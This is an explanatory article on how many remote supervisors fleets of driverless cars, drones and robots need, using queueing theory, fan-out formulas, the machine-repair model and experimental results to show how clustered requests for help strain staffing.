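# How many remote supervisors an autonomous fleet needs when calls for help cluster: fan-out and queueing models

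## The remote support desk as a queue

Companies that run driverless cars, drones and robots employ remote supervisors, who work in an operations centre and help the machines through situations that their software cannot settle alone. This lets the machines work with nobody on board. One supervisor normally serves many machines. Working out how many supervisors a fleet needs is a problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang founded in the early twentieth century by studying telephone traffic.

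Vehicles in one fleet share streets, weather, a mobile network and a software version, so a problem with any of these can make many vehicles need help at once. The usual calculations assume that requests for help arrive independently, and a staffing figure that works under that assumption may be far too low when requests cluster.

### Answering a question and driving from a distance

Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists the kinds of request, also called "exceptions" by engineers, that a driverless car may send. The supervisor may have to interpret hand gestures from someone directing traffic, decide whether a shape is a person or an optical effect, or judge when the car may enter the opposing lane to get around an obstruction.

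In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about remote support. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists give a truck information or advice when it sends a request, for example at an unusual road closure, but cannot steer it. Motional's reply describes a robotaxi that meets odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends the supervisor a view of the scene with a proposed plan. The supervisor approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blockage. The car's software then rechecks the surroundings and carries out the manoeuvre only if it is safe at that moment.

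The support desk provides remote assistance, which the British standards body BSI (2023) defines as event-driven information or advice to a vehicle, its occupants or other road users. The definition excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. BSI defines remote driving as a distant person performing the driving task in real time. The industry consortium AVSC (2023) makes the same distinction, saying that assistance comes "without direct control of the vehicle".

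In practice, the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear. According to its reply, Tesla lets its operators take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Koopman objects to the distinction itself, arguing that what matters for safety is whether the remote person's decision can hurt someone, whether or not that person is steering. Koopman notes that in January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light because a remote operator gave it a wrong instruction.

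That objection concerns responsibility, but staffing depends on how long each job occupies a person. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, describe an assistant as making only tactical choices, which the vehicle executes, while a remote driver also controls steering and speed and must watch the surroundings continuously. A remote driver therefore can't help other vehicles until the drive ends, whereas an assistant may be free again within seconds.

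One person can serve many machines if each needs help only occasionally. A car that needs two minutes of help every two hours uses one sixtieth of a person's time, whereas a safety driver sitting in the car gives it full attention all day. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) compares safety drivers with a "call center for driverless cars", where people attend to a vehicle only when it needs them, and finds that the remote centre uses staff substantially more efficiently. Researchers call the number of machines that one person can look after the fan-out.

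### Load, utilisation and waiting

The workload of a shared support desk depends on how often vehicles ask for help and how long each answer takes. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so a worked example has to use invented numbers.

Suppose a fleet has 3,000 vehicles on the road, and each vehicle sends a request once every two hours on average. The mean handling time, from when a supervisor starts on a request until they are free again, is two minutes. The fleet size matches the one in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which gives 3,000 vehicles and about 70 people on duty. The request rate and handling time are made up, so any similarity between the results and Waymo's staffing is not evidence about Waymo.

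The request rate is 3,000 vehicles divided by 120 minutes, or 25 requests a minute. Multiplying by the handling time gives the offered load, written *a*:

*a* = 25 requests per minute × 2 minutes = 50

Every minute brings in 50 minutes of work, so the fleet keeps 50 supervisors busy on average, a load telephone engineers would call 50 erlangs. The load depends only on the call rate multiplied by the average time per call. If each vehicle asked for help every 20 minutes and needed 20 seconds, the load would also be 50 erlangs. That may be closer to some real desks, since a typical interaction lasts seconds, according to Waymo's reply to Markey.

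With *c* supervisors on duty, each is busy for a share *a/c* of the time, called the utilisation. Utilisation is 83 percent with 60 supervisors and 71 percent with 70. The staffing buffer, *c* − *a*, is 10 supervisors in the first case and 20 in the second.

A desk with exactly 50 supervisors would fail, even though the average workload is enough for 50 people. Supervisors who sit idle in a quiet minute cannot save that time for a busy one, so the backlog would tend to grow for as long as the desk stayed open. The desk needs more than 50 supervisors, and how many more depends on how unevenly the requests arrive.

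A vehicle's waiting time runs from its request for help until a supervisor starts handling it. The probability of waiting is the share of requests that arrive when every supervisor is busy. Both are largely separate from transmission delay, which dominates public argument about remote operators. Waymo reports a median one-way transmission delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds, while a vehicle can wait in the queue for minutes.

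A manager can staff the desk to meet peak demand or to keep the risk of a shortfall tolerable. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), a study of automated cars merging onto highways, looks for both the number of operators that would cover every safety-critical merge in a day and the smallest number that keeps the long-run chance of a shortfall below a chosen limit. Clustering widens the gap between these two numbers, because a rare burst of requests sets the daily maximum while barely changing the long-run average.

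The companies use such quantities to manage their support desks. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to set staffing, and assesses its agents on both handling time and correctness. Zoox says in its reply that it monitors utilisation across its centres in real time. When necessary, it calls in more supervisors, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis in service.

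The effect of a wait depends on the vehicle's situation. An Aurora truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car keeps working on the problem, and the company says the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before an agent answers. Queueing theorists call this abandonment, meaning that the caller leaves the queue before anyone answers. The invented fleet has no abandonment, so a person must handle all 25 of its requests each minute.

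It also assumes that each supervisor takes one request at a time, as Wolf and colleagues do when they define the role. This is more a convention than a fixed limit. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways of controlling vehicles remotely at road works, reports that operators could manage several requests at once, within limits, though these operators were alert and rested.

### The same average with different waits

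A much smaller desk might have one supervisor, who receives six requests in an hour and spends exactly two minutes on each. The supervisor is busy for 12 minutes of the hour, so the offered load is 0.2. The table shows two ways the six requests could arrive.

| Request | Spread out: arrives at minute | Wait (minutes) | Bunched: arrives at minute | Wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
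| 2 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| 4 | 35 | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| 5 | 45 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| 6 | 55 | 0 | 22 | 8 |

No vehicle waits in the spread-out hour, but in the bunched hour five of the six wait, and the mean wait across all six is four minutes, twice the handling time. An hourly report would show the same number of requests, handling time and utilisation (20 percent) for both hours. The desk would need four supervisors to remove every wait from the bunched hour, and all four would be idle for most of it.

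### Why independence makes large desks cheap

Real requests do not come at neat ten-minute intervals. The standard model of irregular but unconnected requests is the Poisson process, in which the chance of a request in the next instant is always the same, whatever has happened so far. If requests come at an average rate λ, the probability of exactly *k* of them in a period of length *t* is

P(*k*) = e^(−λt) (λt)^k / k!

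The property of this formula that matters most for staffing is that the variance of the count equals its mean. The hypothetical fleet sends an average of 25 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 5 (the square root of 25), so it sends between 15 and 35 in nearly every minute.

On an ordinary day, the combined requests from a large fleet should be close to Poisson, even when a single car's requests follow some other pattern. This is because each vehicle contributes only a tiny part of the stream, provided that their problems are unrelated, as when one car has trouble with a delivery van and another has trouble at a crossing.

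With an unlimited supply of supervisors, the number busy at any moment would also follow a Poisson distribution, with mean equal to the load *a* and standard deviation √*a*. The load grows in proportion to the fleet, but the standard deviation grows only as the square root of the load, because unrelated ups and downs largely cancel. A crude staffing rule that illustrates this effect is to cover the load plus two standard deviations, rounded up.

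| Vehicles | Offered load | Standard deviation | Supervisors | Utilisation | Vehicles per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | 1.4 | 5 | 40% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 7.1 | 65 | 77% | 46 |
| 300,000 | 5,000 | 70.7 | 5,142 | 97% | 58 |

The largest desk is busy almost all the time, yet it has as much spare capacity, measured in standard deviations, as the smallest. Better automation can also reduce the number of supervisors needed per car. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) finds that when a fleet's cars cooperate as they merge, this number falls as more automated cars join the road.

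All of the savings in the table depend on vehicles needing help independently, though, because pooling only averages out problems that vehicles have separately. If something doubles every vehicle's request rate at once, the loads become 4, 100 and 10,000. The five people at the smallest desk can still barely keep up, but the two larger desks, which looked much more efficient, now receive requests far faster than they can clear them.

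### Batches, bursts and common shocks

Requests can cluster in several ways, and the remedies differ.

A batch is a group of requests that arrive at the same instant, as when ten cars in a line reach a closed road. If the invented fleet sent all its requests in batches of ten, it would send 2.5 batches a minute. That is still 25 requests a minute, so the offered load would still be 50. Daw and colleagues build their staffing model around batches, but in the scheme they study, a single car produces each batch. When the car predicts trouble, it sends many simulated versions of the next few moments to different people to judge.

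A burst is a period in which the request rate rises for the whole fleet, for instance during heavy rain. Too many requests arrive in the same half hour, though not necessarily at the same moment. Daw and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms from the mathematical literature. In a Hawkes process, each request makes another more likely for a while, as might happen if one stopped car blocked the next. In a Cox process, an outside influence drives the rate up and down. Daily traffic patterns also change the rate, but a manager who can predict them can schedule staff to match. Bursts cause problems when they are unforeseen or end before extra staff can log in.

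A common shock is a single event that makes much of the fleet need help at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog during one such event, the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. Vehicles may then also block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to robotaxis doing this, and warned that remote assistance that treats each vehicle as independent may struggle when some have to move before others can.

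Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support every vehicle in the United States if all of them drove themselves, needed help once in 397 hours of operation and took five minutes of an operator's time. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency lockdown left all of them needing a remote driver at once, the national workforce could not serve Boston alone. Part of the gap comes from switching from brief assistance to continuous driving, which ties each operator to one car, and the rest comes from all the vehicles needing help at the same time.

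Any of these can happen in the hypothetical fleet while its long-run average stays at 25 requests a minute and its offered load at 50. How many more than 50 supervisors must be on duty in each case?

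## Fan-out from neglect time and interaction time

The simplest version of the staffing problem has one supervisor. Researchers in human-robot interaction studied it in the early 2000s, when a working robot often needed several people to run it, and based their answer on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a supervisor needs to bring one machine back to acceptable running. At a support desk, interaction time is the handling time, and neglect time is the time from the end of one request to the start of the same machine's next request.

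### One supervisor making the rounds

Suppose that a warehouse has identical robots, each of which works for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. The supervisor helps robot 1 from minute 0 to minute 2. Robot 1 will not need anyone again until minute 20, which leaves 18 minutes for other robots, enough for nine visits of 2 minutes each. The supervisor finishes with robot 10 at minute 20, just as robot 1 falls due, and the round starts again. The fan-out is the nine other robots plus the first:

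fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 18/2 + 1 = 10

The same result follows from the share of the supervisor's time that one robot takes up, which researchers call robot attention demand (RAD):

RAD = IT / (IT + NT) = 2/20 = 0.1

Fan-out is 1/RAD, so if each robot takes a tenth of a person's time, one person can look after ten. Fractions round down because a supervisor can't run part of a robot. With a neglect time of 17 minutes, the formula gives 9.5, so the supervisor can keep only nine robots going without a wait.

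An eleventh robot would lengthen the round to 22 minutes. Each robot would then work or receive help for 20 of every 22 minutes and stand idle for the other 2, so on average 11 × 20/22 = 10 robots would be in use. With twelve robots the average is 12 × 20/24, which is also 10, so adding robots beyond the fan-out increases idle time but not output.

In queueing terms, each robot contributes an offered load of 0.1, so ten robots keep their supervisor busy 100 percent of the time. Staffing by fan-out therefore leaves no spare capacity. The invented fleet of 3,000 cars, with a neglect time of 118 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, has a fan-out of 60, which implies 50 supervisors. That only matches the offered load, so the desk would fall behind. The supervisor of the ten robots keeps up only because every visit starts and ends on schedule.

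### What the derivation takes for granted

The derivation applies only to identical machines. For mixed teams, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, instead test whether each machine's neglect time is at least as long as the combined interaction times of all the others. One machine can make the whole team fail. Suppose robot A runs for 4 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, while robot B runs for an hour and then needs 5. Together they would take up only 41 percent of a supervisor's time, but the team fails the test because robot A can run out of useful work during the 5 minutes the supervisor spends on robot B.

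The machines must also be independent, which for Crandall and colleagues means that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Robotaxis that block one another do not meet this condition, because helping one may not get it moving.

A third requirement is that the robots need attention one after another. At the start of a shift, all ten warehouse robots may need their first instructions at the same moment. The supervisor reaches the last of them after 18 minutes, and the average wait is 9 minutes. Because the supervisor released the robots 2 minutes apart, they need attention 2 minutes apart from then on, and no robot has to wait. But any event that stops all ten together, such as a lost network connection, makes the last robot wait 18 minutes again. One such event hardly changes a month's average neglect and interaction times, so the calculated fan-out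 stays close to 10.

The fan-out of 10 also assumes that switching between robots takes no time. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to understand each robot's situation, a visit takes 2.5 minutes and the fan-out drops to 8.2. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the standard measure ignores false alarms. If each warehouse robot also raised one false alarm per cycle, and the supervisor took a minute to dismiss it, each robot would take up 3 minutes of attention in every 20 and the fan-out would be 6.7.

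### Neglect curves and robot races

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), proposed fan-out as a measure of how far a robot's autonomy extends one person's attention. They plot a robot's effectiveness against the time since someone last attended to it. Effectiveness falls over time, and neglect time ends when it reaches the lowest acceptable level. Raising that level shortens neglect time, and so does a more cluttered environment. Slowing a robot down lengthens neglect time because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to reach its target, so a longer neglect time is not always better.

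Interaction time is harder to measure because the supervisor spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding that robot's situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots, so interaction time tends to rise with fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich thought the effort of understanding each new robot's situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

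Olsen and Wood reported the first substantial test in *Fan-out* (2004). They wrote the formula as activity time divided by interaction time, where activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command. If a robot works throughout the interaction, its activity time is neglect time plus interaction time (NT + IT), and the fan-out is NT/IT + 1. If it stands still while the supervisor helps it, the fan-out is NT/IT. If robots stop during help in the warehouse, ten of them would still take up all the supervisor's time, but only nine would be productive at any moment.

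The volunteers searched a simulated maze for targets by dragging each robot's goal across a screen. They used the same controls for three types of robot. "Simple" robots stopped at the first obstacle, "bounce" robots deflected off it and kept going, and "plan" robots computed a path around any obstacles within sensor range.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by putting a robot in a random place with a random goal and timing it until it stopped. These times were consistently too long, because in real use people redirected robots that they saw heading for dead ends and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. So they timed real use instead, from each command until the robot stopped or received another. To measure fan-out, they gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. This method relies on the plateau described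 above, where extra robots only add idle time.

Some early volunteers took their payment without trying very hard, so the researchers held races with cash prizes. Eight people ran eight races in each competition. The table shows two of the competitions, which differed only in the density of obstacles in the maze.

| Robot | Obstacle density | Mean activity time | Mean fan-out | Computed interaction effort |
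|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

In the denser maze, activity time was 3.3 times as long for plan robots as for simple ones, and fan-out was 3.5 times as high. The last column is activity time divided by fan-out, which should stay constant if the formula is right and the controls are the same. This ratio did not differ significantly between robot types. That is decent support for the formula, but nobody timed the interactions. Interaction effort was calculated from the equation being tested, so the races could show that the equation was consistent but not that measured interaction times would have predicted fan-out.

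Another competition varied the robots' speed. Slowing the bounce robots from the highest setting to the lowest raised their fan-out from 1.62 to 4.44. It also raised the computed effort per interaction from 2.53 to 3.51, although the controls had not changed. If the effort had stayed at 2.53, the slow robots' fan-out would have been about 5.4. Each extra robot apparently made the others take slightly more effort to supervise, as Olsen and Goodrich had expected.

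The task can also limit fan-out. In early trials, all the robots started in one corner of the maze and got in each other's way, which kept fan-out low even when the supervisor had attention to spare. Olsen and Wood had to spread the robots around the edges before they could measure the supervisor's limit.

### Predicting a team from a single robot

Testing teams of every size is slow, so Crandall and colleagues tried to obtain neglect time and interaction time from experiments on individual robots. Whenever an operator finished with a simulated robot, the software kept the operator away from it for 5 to 60 seconds and assigned arithmetic problems or a second robot to drive. The researchers derived the neglect time for any chosen performance standard from the drop in the robot's performance, and the interaction time from how long it took to recover. Forty students completed 120 ten-minute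 sessions with three kinds of control: a joystick, an instruction for the next junction, and a list of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following waypoints were still performing at about 40 percent of capacity, while the others were at or near zero.

The researchers repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight users played Tetris during the periods of neglect. Waypoint control again withstood neglect better, but junction-by-junction control now reached a higher peak performance. The real robot estimated its own position imprecisely, so it misplaced some waypoints. A neglect time measured in a simulator may therefore be a poor predictor of the neglect time for the same software on a street.

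For the team test, 13 people supplied measurements for two control schemes, and 24 others each managed three robots. The predicted completion times were close to the real ones in simple mazes, and the predictions ranked the possible teams almost correctly in all mazes. In complex mazes, teams that relied on junction-by-junction control finished much faster than predicted because their operators stationed robots in different areas and waited for a target to appear near one of them. This worked because any robot could collect any target. That violated the independence assumption in a way that helped the supervisor, whereas common shocks violate it in a way that hurts the supervisor.

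### Neglect time depends on the supervisor

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, measured neglect time and interaction time in a simulation. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight robots in eight-minute missions to carry objects out of a maze. To pick up each object, the supervisor had to find an American city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a video image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out, and it was highest with between four and six robots.

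In the table, the formula and the supervisor's busy share are calculated from the average times.

| Robots | IT (seconds) | NT (seconds) | Wait per cycle (seconds) | NT/IT + 1 | Supervisor busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 74% |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 84% |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 90% |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 93% |

Crandall and Cummings report a slightly higher prediction of 2.45 for two robots, but with either figure the formula gives very different answers for the same robots and controls. Most of the answers are also too low, even though the formula is supposed to give an upper limit.

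The cause is the neglect time, which more than doubled although the robots' software stayed the same. In a second article on the same experiment, *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) explain that people with two robots used their spare time to change routes that looked wrong. People with eight robots left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. So NT/IT + 1 is an upper limit only if NT measures how long a machine could have run, rather than how long a particular supervisor chose to leave it. A company that measures neglect time in a small pilot, with attentive staff and few vehicles, may well underestimate its fan-out.

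The waiting times suggest the opposite. Even with two robots, each waited nearly 9 seconds per cycle, although the supervisor spent about a quarter of the time interacting with neither. A robot could be waiting because the supervisor was busy with the other one or had not noticed that it had stopped. With eight robots, each spent half its time waiting. Crandall and Cummings also found that as the team grew, people got worse at choosing the right robot to help next. They compared four published ways of predicting fan-out, including one that adds waiting time to the formula, and none was consistently right.

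A larger experiment with similar missions showed the same plateau. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2009), Crandall, Cummings and Nehme had 64 people manage teams of two to eight simulated vehicles. Teams collected more objects with each increase up to six vehicles, but teams of eight did not do significantly better than teams of six, and larger teams tended to leave more vehicles behind. They concluded that neglect time and interaction time were "not rich enough" to describe such a system. They instead built a simulation that sorts vehicles into 22 states and uses recorded data for how each state develops, how long the supervisor takes to choose a vehicle and which one they choose. It reproduced the number of objects collected almost exactly, but it needed far more data than average neglect and interaction times.

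Together, the experiments suggest that the formula is better at ranking designs than at predicting how many machines one supervisor can handle. It correctly implies that fan-out rises when machines run longer on their own and interactions are quicker, and it often identifies which of two systems will need fewer people. Using it to set staffing levels is risky because it leaves the supervisor no spare time. In simulations of several operators sharing a set of robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that operators may be more effective when they work below maximum capacity.

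### Machines that can wait and machines that cannot

A robot that stops in a maze mostly just loses time. If robots can wait safely, a manager can run more of them than the fan-out and accept that some will sit idle. In a warehouse where robots need help at perfectly regular intervals, the extra robots add nothing. When they need help irregularly, an extra robot may need attention while all the others are running well and the supervisor would otherwise be idle. The best number of robots depends on what an idle robot costs compared with an idle person.

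Some machines may need an answer at once, such as a drone whose battery is running out or a car that is merging into fast traffic and cannot judge the gap. The supervisor must then be free when the call comes, so even a low fan-out may be too high. Suppose two such machines each take up a tenth of a supervisor's time and call at random. Whenever one calls, there is a 10 percent chance that the supervisor is already busy with the other. If that is unacceptable, each machine needs its own supervisor, even though the formula allows ten machines per supervisor. The test that Crandall and colleagues use for mixed teams is a strict model of this kind, because it requires the supervisor to get around all the other machines before any one machine's neglect time runs out.

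Engineers can move a machine from one group to the other by giving it a safe way to stop. If nobody answers an urgent request from an Aurora truck, the truck can pull off the freeway and wait for help. This helps less if many stopped vehicles block the road.

### Potential and actual fan-out

Neglect time in the maze experiments conflated the robot's ability with the supervisor's habits. Perkins (2025) separates them in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of West Florida. One variable measures only what the robot can do alone, and another measures how the supervisor distributes attention. Potential fan-out is the theoretical maximum under ideal conditions. Actual fan-out depends on how well the supervisor's attention matches the robots' real needs, so better autonomy gains little if the supervisor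 keeps checking on robots that are doing fine.

Perkins reports that this model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones across three experiments. He describes the older models as overly optimistic, whereas Crandall and Cummings mostly found the basic formula's predictions too low. These findings are compatible because the prediction depends on how neglect time is measured. If it is measured on an unsupervised robot, it ignores the supervisor's habit of stepping in early, and the predicted fan-out is too high. Measurements taken with a supervisor who has time to spare include that habit, so they give a prediction that is too low for a bigger team.

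The dissertation also extends fan-out to supervisors who command groups. If one 2-minute instruction served five warehouse robots, ten groups would fit into the round and one person could direct 50 robots. Perkins finds that group control is necessary for very large teams but makes it harder to observe and direct individual members. Group control could also help with clustered requests if one instruction suits every machine in the cluster. A single detour might work for ten cars stopped by the same closed road, but if a power cut stopped them at different junctions, each would probably need a separate decision.

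### One operator and ten robot arms

A recent estimate applies the same arithmetic to robots that train themselves. *Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to teach a robot arm a hard job, such as fitting a disk over a rod, from reversed recordings of the easy opposite job, taking the disk off. The arm alternates between the two jobs, so each attempt sets up the scene for the next. When it fails to reset the scene, it pauses until an operator does.

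The researchers timed one robot on four tasks. They then estimated the load on an operator looking after ten robots by multiplying the ratio of help time to running time by ten. The last column below uses the same ratio to show how many robots would keep one operator busy all the time, rounded down.

| Task | Running time (seconds) | Help time (seconds) | Operator's load, ten robots | Robots at full load |
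|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 | 21 | 8.5% | 117 |
| Mouse | 1,909 | 45 | 23.6% | 42 |
| Test tube | 1,365 | 42 | 30.8% | 32 |
| Brush | 1,030 | 23 | 22.3% | 44 |

No operator has supervised ten of these robots at once; the figures are extrapolated from a trial of one robot, on the assumption that each would behave like it. Qiao and colleagues also warn that the averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". They suggest staggering the robots' work and queueing the remaining alerts, so that only the robot that needs help has to pause, but they have not measured the benefit.

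Their warning matters even when the operator's average load is low. Each test-tube robot needs help about 3 percent of the time. If the ten robots' needs are unrelated, two or more will need help at once only about 4 percent of the time. But if a shared fault stops all ten together, and each needs its 42 seconds of help in one stretch, the last robot waits 378 seconds while the operator helps the other nine, even though the operator's average load is still 30.8 percent.

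## Waiting for a single busy supervisor

The ten warehouse robots keep their supervisor fully occupied without ever waiting, but only because each runs for exactly 18 minutes and then needs exactly 2 minutes of help. If 18 and 2 are only averages, some robots will stop while the supervisor is busy with another, and at other times the supervisor will be idle. Operations researchers describe this situation with the machine-repair model, also called the finite-source queue. In this model, a fixed number of machines, N, run, stop, wait their turn and restart once one person has dealt with them. *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2004) applies the same mathematics to coal trains that share an unloader and terminals that share a computer.

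### Ten robots that stop at random

The basic model assumes that running times and interaction times are exponentially distributed. A robot that has run for half an hour is therefore as likely to stop in the next minute as one that has just restarted, and an interaction's chance of ending in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. The supervisor helps robots in the order they stopped.

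A running robot stops on average once every NT minutes. If *n* robots have stopped, only the other N − *n* can send a new request, because the stopped ones are already in the queue or receiving help. With all ten running, a request comes every 1.8 minutes on average, and the average gap grows to 18 minutes when only one is still running.

Over a long period, the number of stopped robots must rise from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back again. If P(*n*) is the share of time with *n* robots stopped, then

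P(*n*) × (N − *n*)/NT = P(*n* + 1) × 1/IT

Applying this repeatedly from *n* = 0 gives

P(*n*) = N!/(N − *n*)! × (IT/NT)^*n* × P(0)

where P(0) has whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the ten robots, IT/NT is 1/9 and P(0) comes to 0.168. The supervisor therefore has nothing to do for 16.8 percent of the time, yet five or more robots are out of action for 16.4 percent of it.

The other figures follow from P(0). The supervisor is busy 83.2 percent of the time and restarts a robot every 2 minutes while busy, which averages 0.416 restarts a minute, or 25 an hour instead of 30. Stops must balance restarts in the long run, and each robot runs for an average of 18 minutes between stops, so the average number of robots running is 0.416 × 18 = 7.49, compared with 9 when everything is regular. With ten robots, each is restarted every 24.04 minutes on average. It spends 20 of those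 minutes running or receiving help and the other 4.04 waiting.

The table repeats the calculation for other team sizes.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Running, regular times | Running, random times | Mean wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 39% | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 56% | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 71% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 83% | 9.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 92% | 9.0 | 8.3 | 6.2 |

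The "regular" column follows from two upper limits on the number of running robots. The lecture notes *Machine-repairmen problem* derive one by assuming that no machine ever waits and the other by assuming that the repairman is never idle. Here the limits are 0.9 N and 9, and they are equal at N = 10. Sztrik calls this team size the saturation number, and its formula is identical to NT/IT + 1. It would be the largest team without interference "if nature were kind", as Sztrik puts it, and every duration were exact. With random times, the number of running robots falls furthest below the limits at this team size, so ignoring randomness causes the largest error when the team size equals the fan-out.

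An eleventh robot is no longer useless, however. It raises the average number running by 0.42, and a twelfth adds another 0.34.

Making the stops more regular would not help by itself. *Machine-repairmen problem* shows that as long as interaction times are exponential, the results depend on the mean running time but not on the spread of running times. Robots would still wait 4.04 minutes on average if every run lasted exactly 18 minutes. But if every interaction took exactly 2 minutes and only the running times varied, the mean wait would fall to 2.9 minutes and 7.9 robots would be running. A manager who can cut short the occasional very long job therefore gains more than one who evens out the time between stops.

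The request rate falls as more robots stop, which limits the queue. If requests kept coming at 25 an hour however many robots had stopped, the supervisor would be just as busy, but the mean wait would rise to 9.9 minutes. The effect is strong only in small teams. In the invented fleet of 3,000 cars, 60 stopped cars lower the request rate by only 2 percent, which is why models of large fleets usually leave this effect out.

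### All ten stop together

If a network failure instead stops all ten robots at once, the mean wait is 9 minutes and the last robot waits 18, as at the start of a shift. In the random model, only 13 percent of stops lead to a wait of more than 9 minutes, and only 1.2 percent to a wait of more than 18. If the interaction times are random too, the last robot's wait after a network failure still averages 18 minutes, but it exceeds 24 minutes in about 15 percent of these failures.

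Independent stops hardly ever produce this situation. By the formula for P(*n*), all ten robots are out of action 0.017 percent of the time, or about 2 minutes in every eight days of continuous work. Even then, the robots have stopped one after another, and the supervisor has been helping them throughout.

Recovery also takes longer than the 20 minutes needed to help ten robots once, because the first robots to restart begin to stop again while the last are still waiting. On average, the number of stopped robots takes 21 minutes to fall to three, which is close to normal, and the supervisor works for 42 minutes before having a free moment, compared with 9 minutes in an ordinary busy spell.

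### Waits that the supervisor does not notice

In these calculations, a robot waits only while the supervisor is helping another one. A supervisor may also fail to notice that a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured both kinds of wait for drones and added them to the fan-out formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

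Wait time (WT) is the time spent in the queue plus the delay caused when the supervisor loses track of what is happening, known as a loss of situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as a more cautious upper limit on team size, not an exact prediction.

In MAUVE, a simulator built to measure the waits, one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The supervisor changed the plans when threats or targets moved, approved or carried out the arming and firing of weapons, and answered questions from a simulated superior officer. Twelve people took part, nine of them serving officers or trainees. After at least 90 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required new plans and one with thirteen.

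The participants were split among four designs of decision support, three people to each. The "manual" design listed the schedule in a table, and the "passive" design drew it as a timeline. The "active" design also marked periods when several drones would need attention together and suggested changes to avoid them. The "superactive" design used what engineers call management by exception, in which the software armed and fired by itself unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

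Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when queueing behind another drone, 82 seconds while the supervisor worked out a solution, and 264 seconds when the supervisor had not noticed that they needed help. Typically, the supervisor had forgotten to fire and left a drone circling, or had not redirected a drone that was flying into a threat area. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones.

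In the harder sessions, adding the waits to the formula lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the design. The drop was smallest for management by exception, where automation had removed most of the routine work but people still overlooked drones that needed new plans.

The active design was meant to prevent queues but did worse. People fixated on the software's warnings about future bottlenecks and kept rearranging the schedule while losing track of what was currently happening. Several long queues formed late in the sessions when difficult changes of plan piled up. Following a suggestion sometimes removed one conflict and created another.

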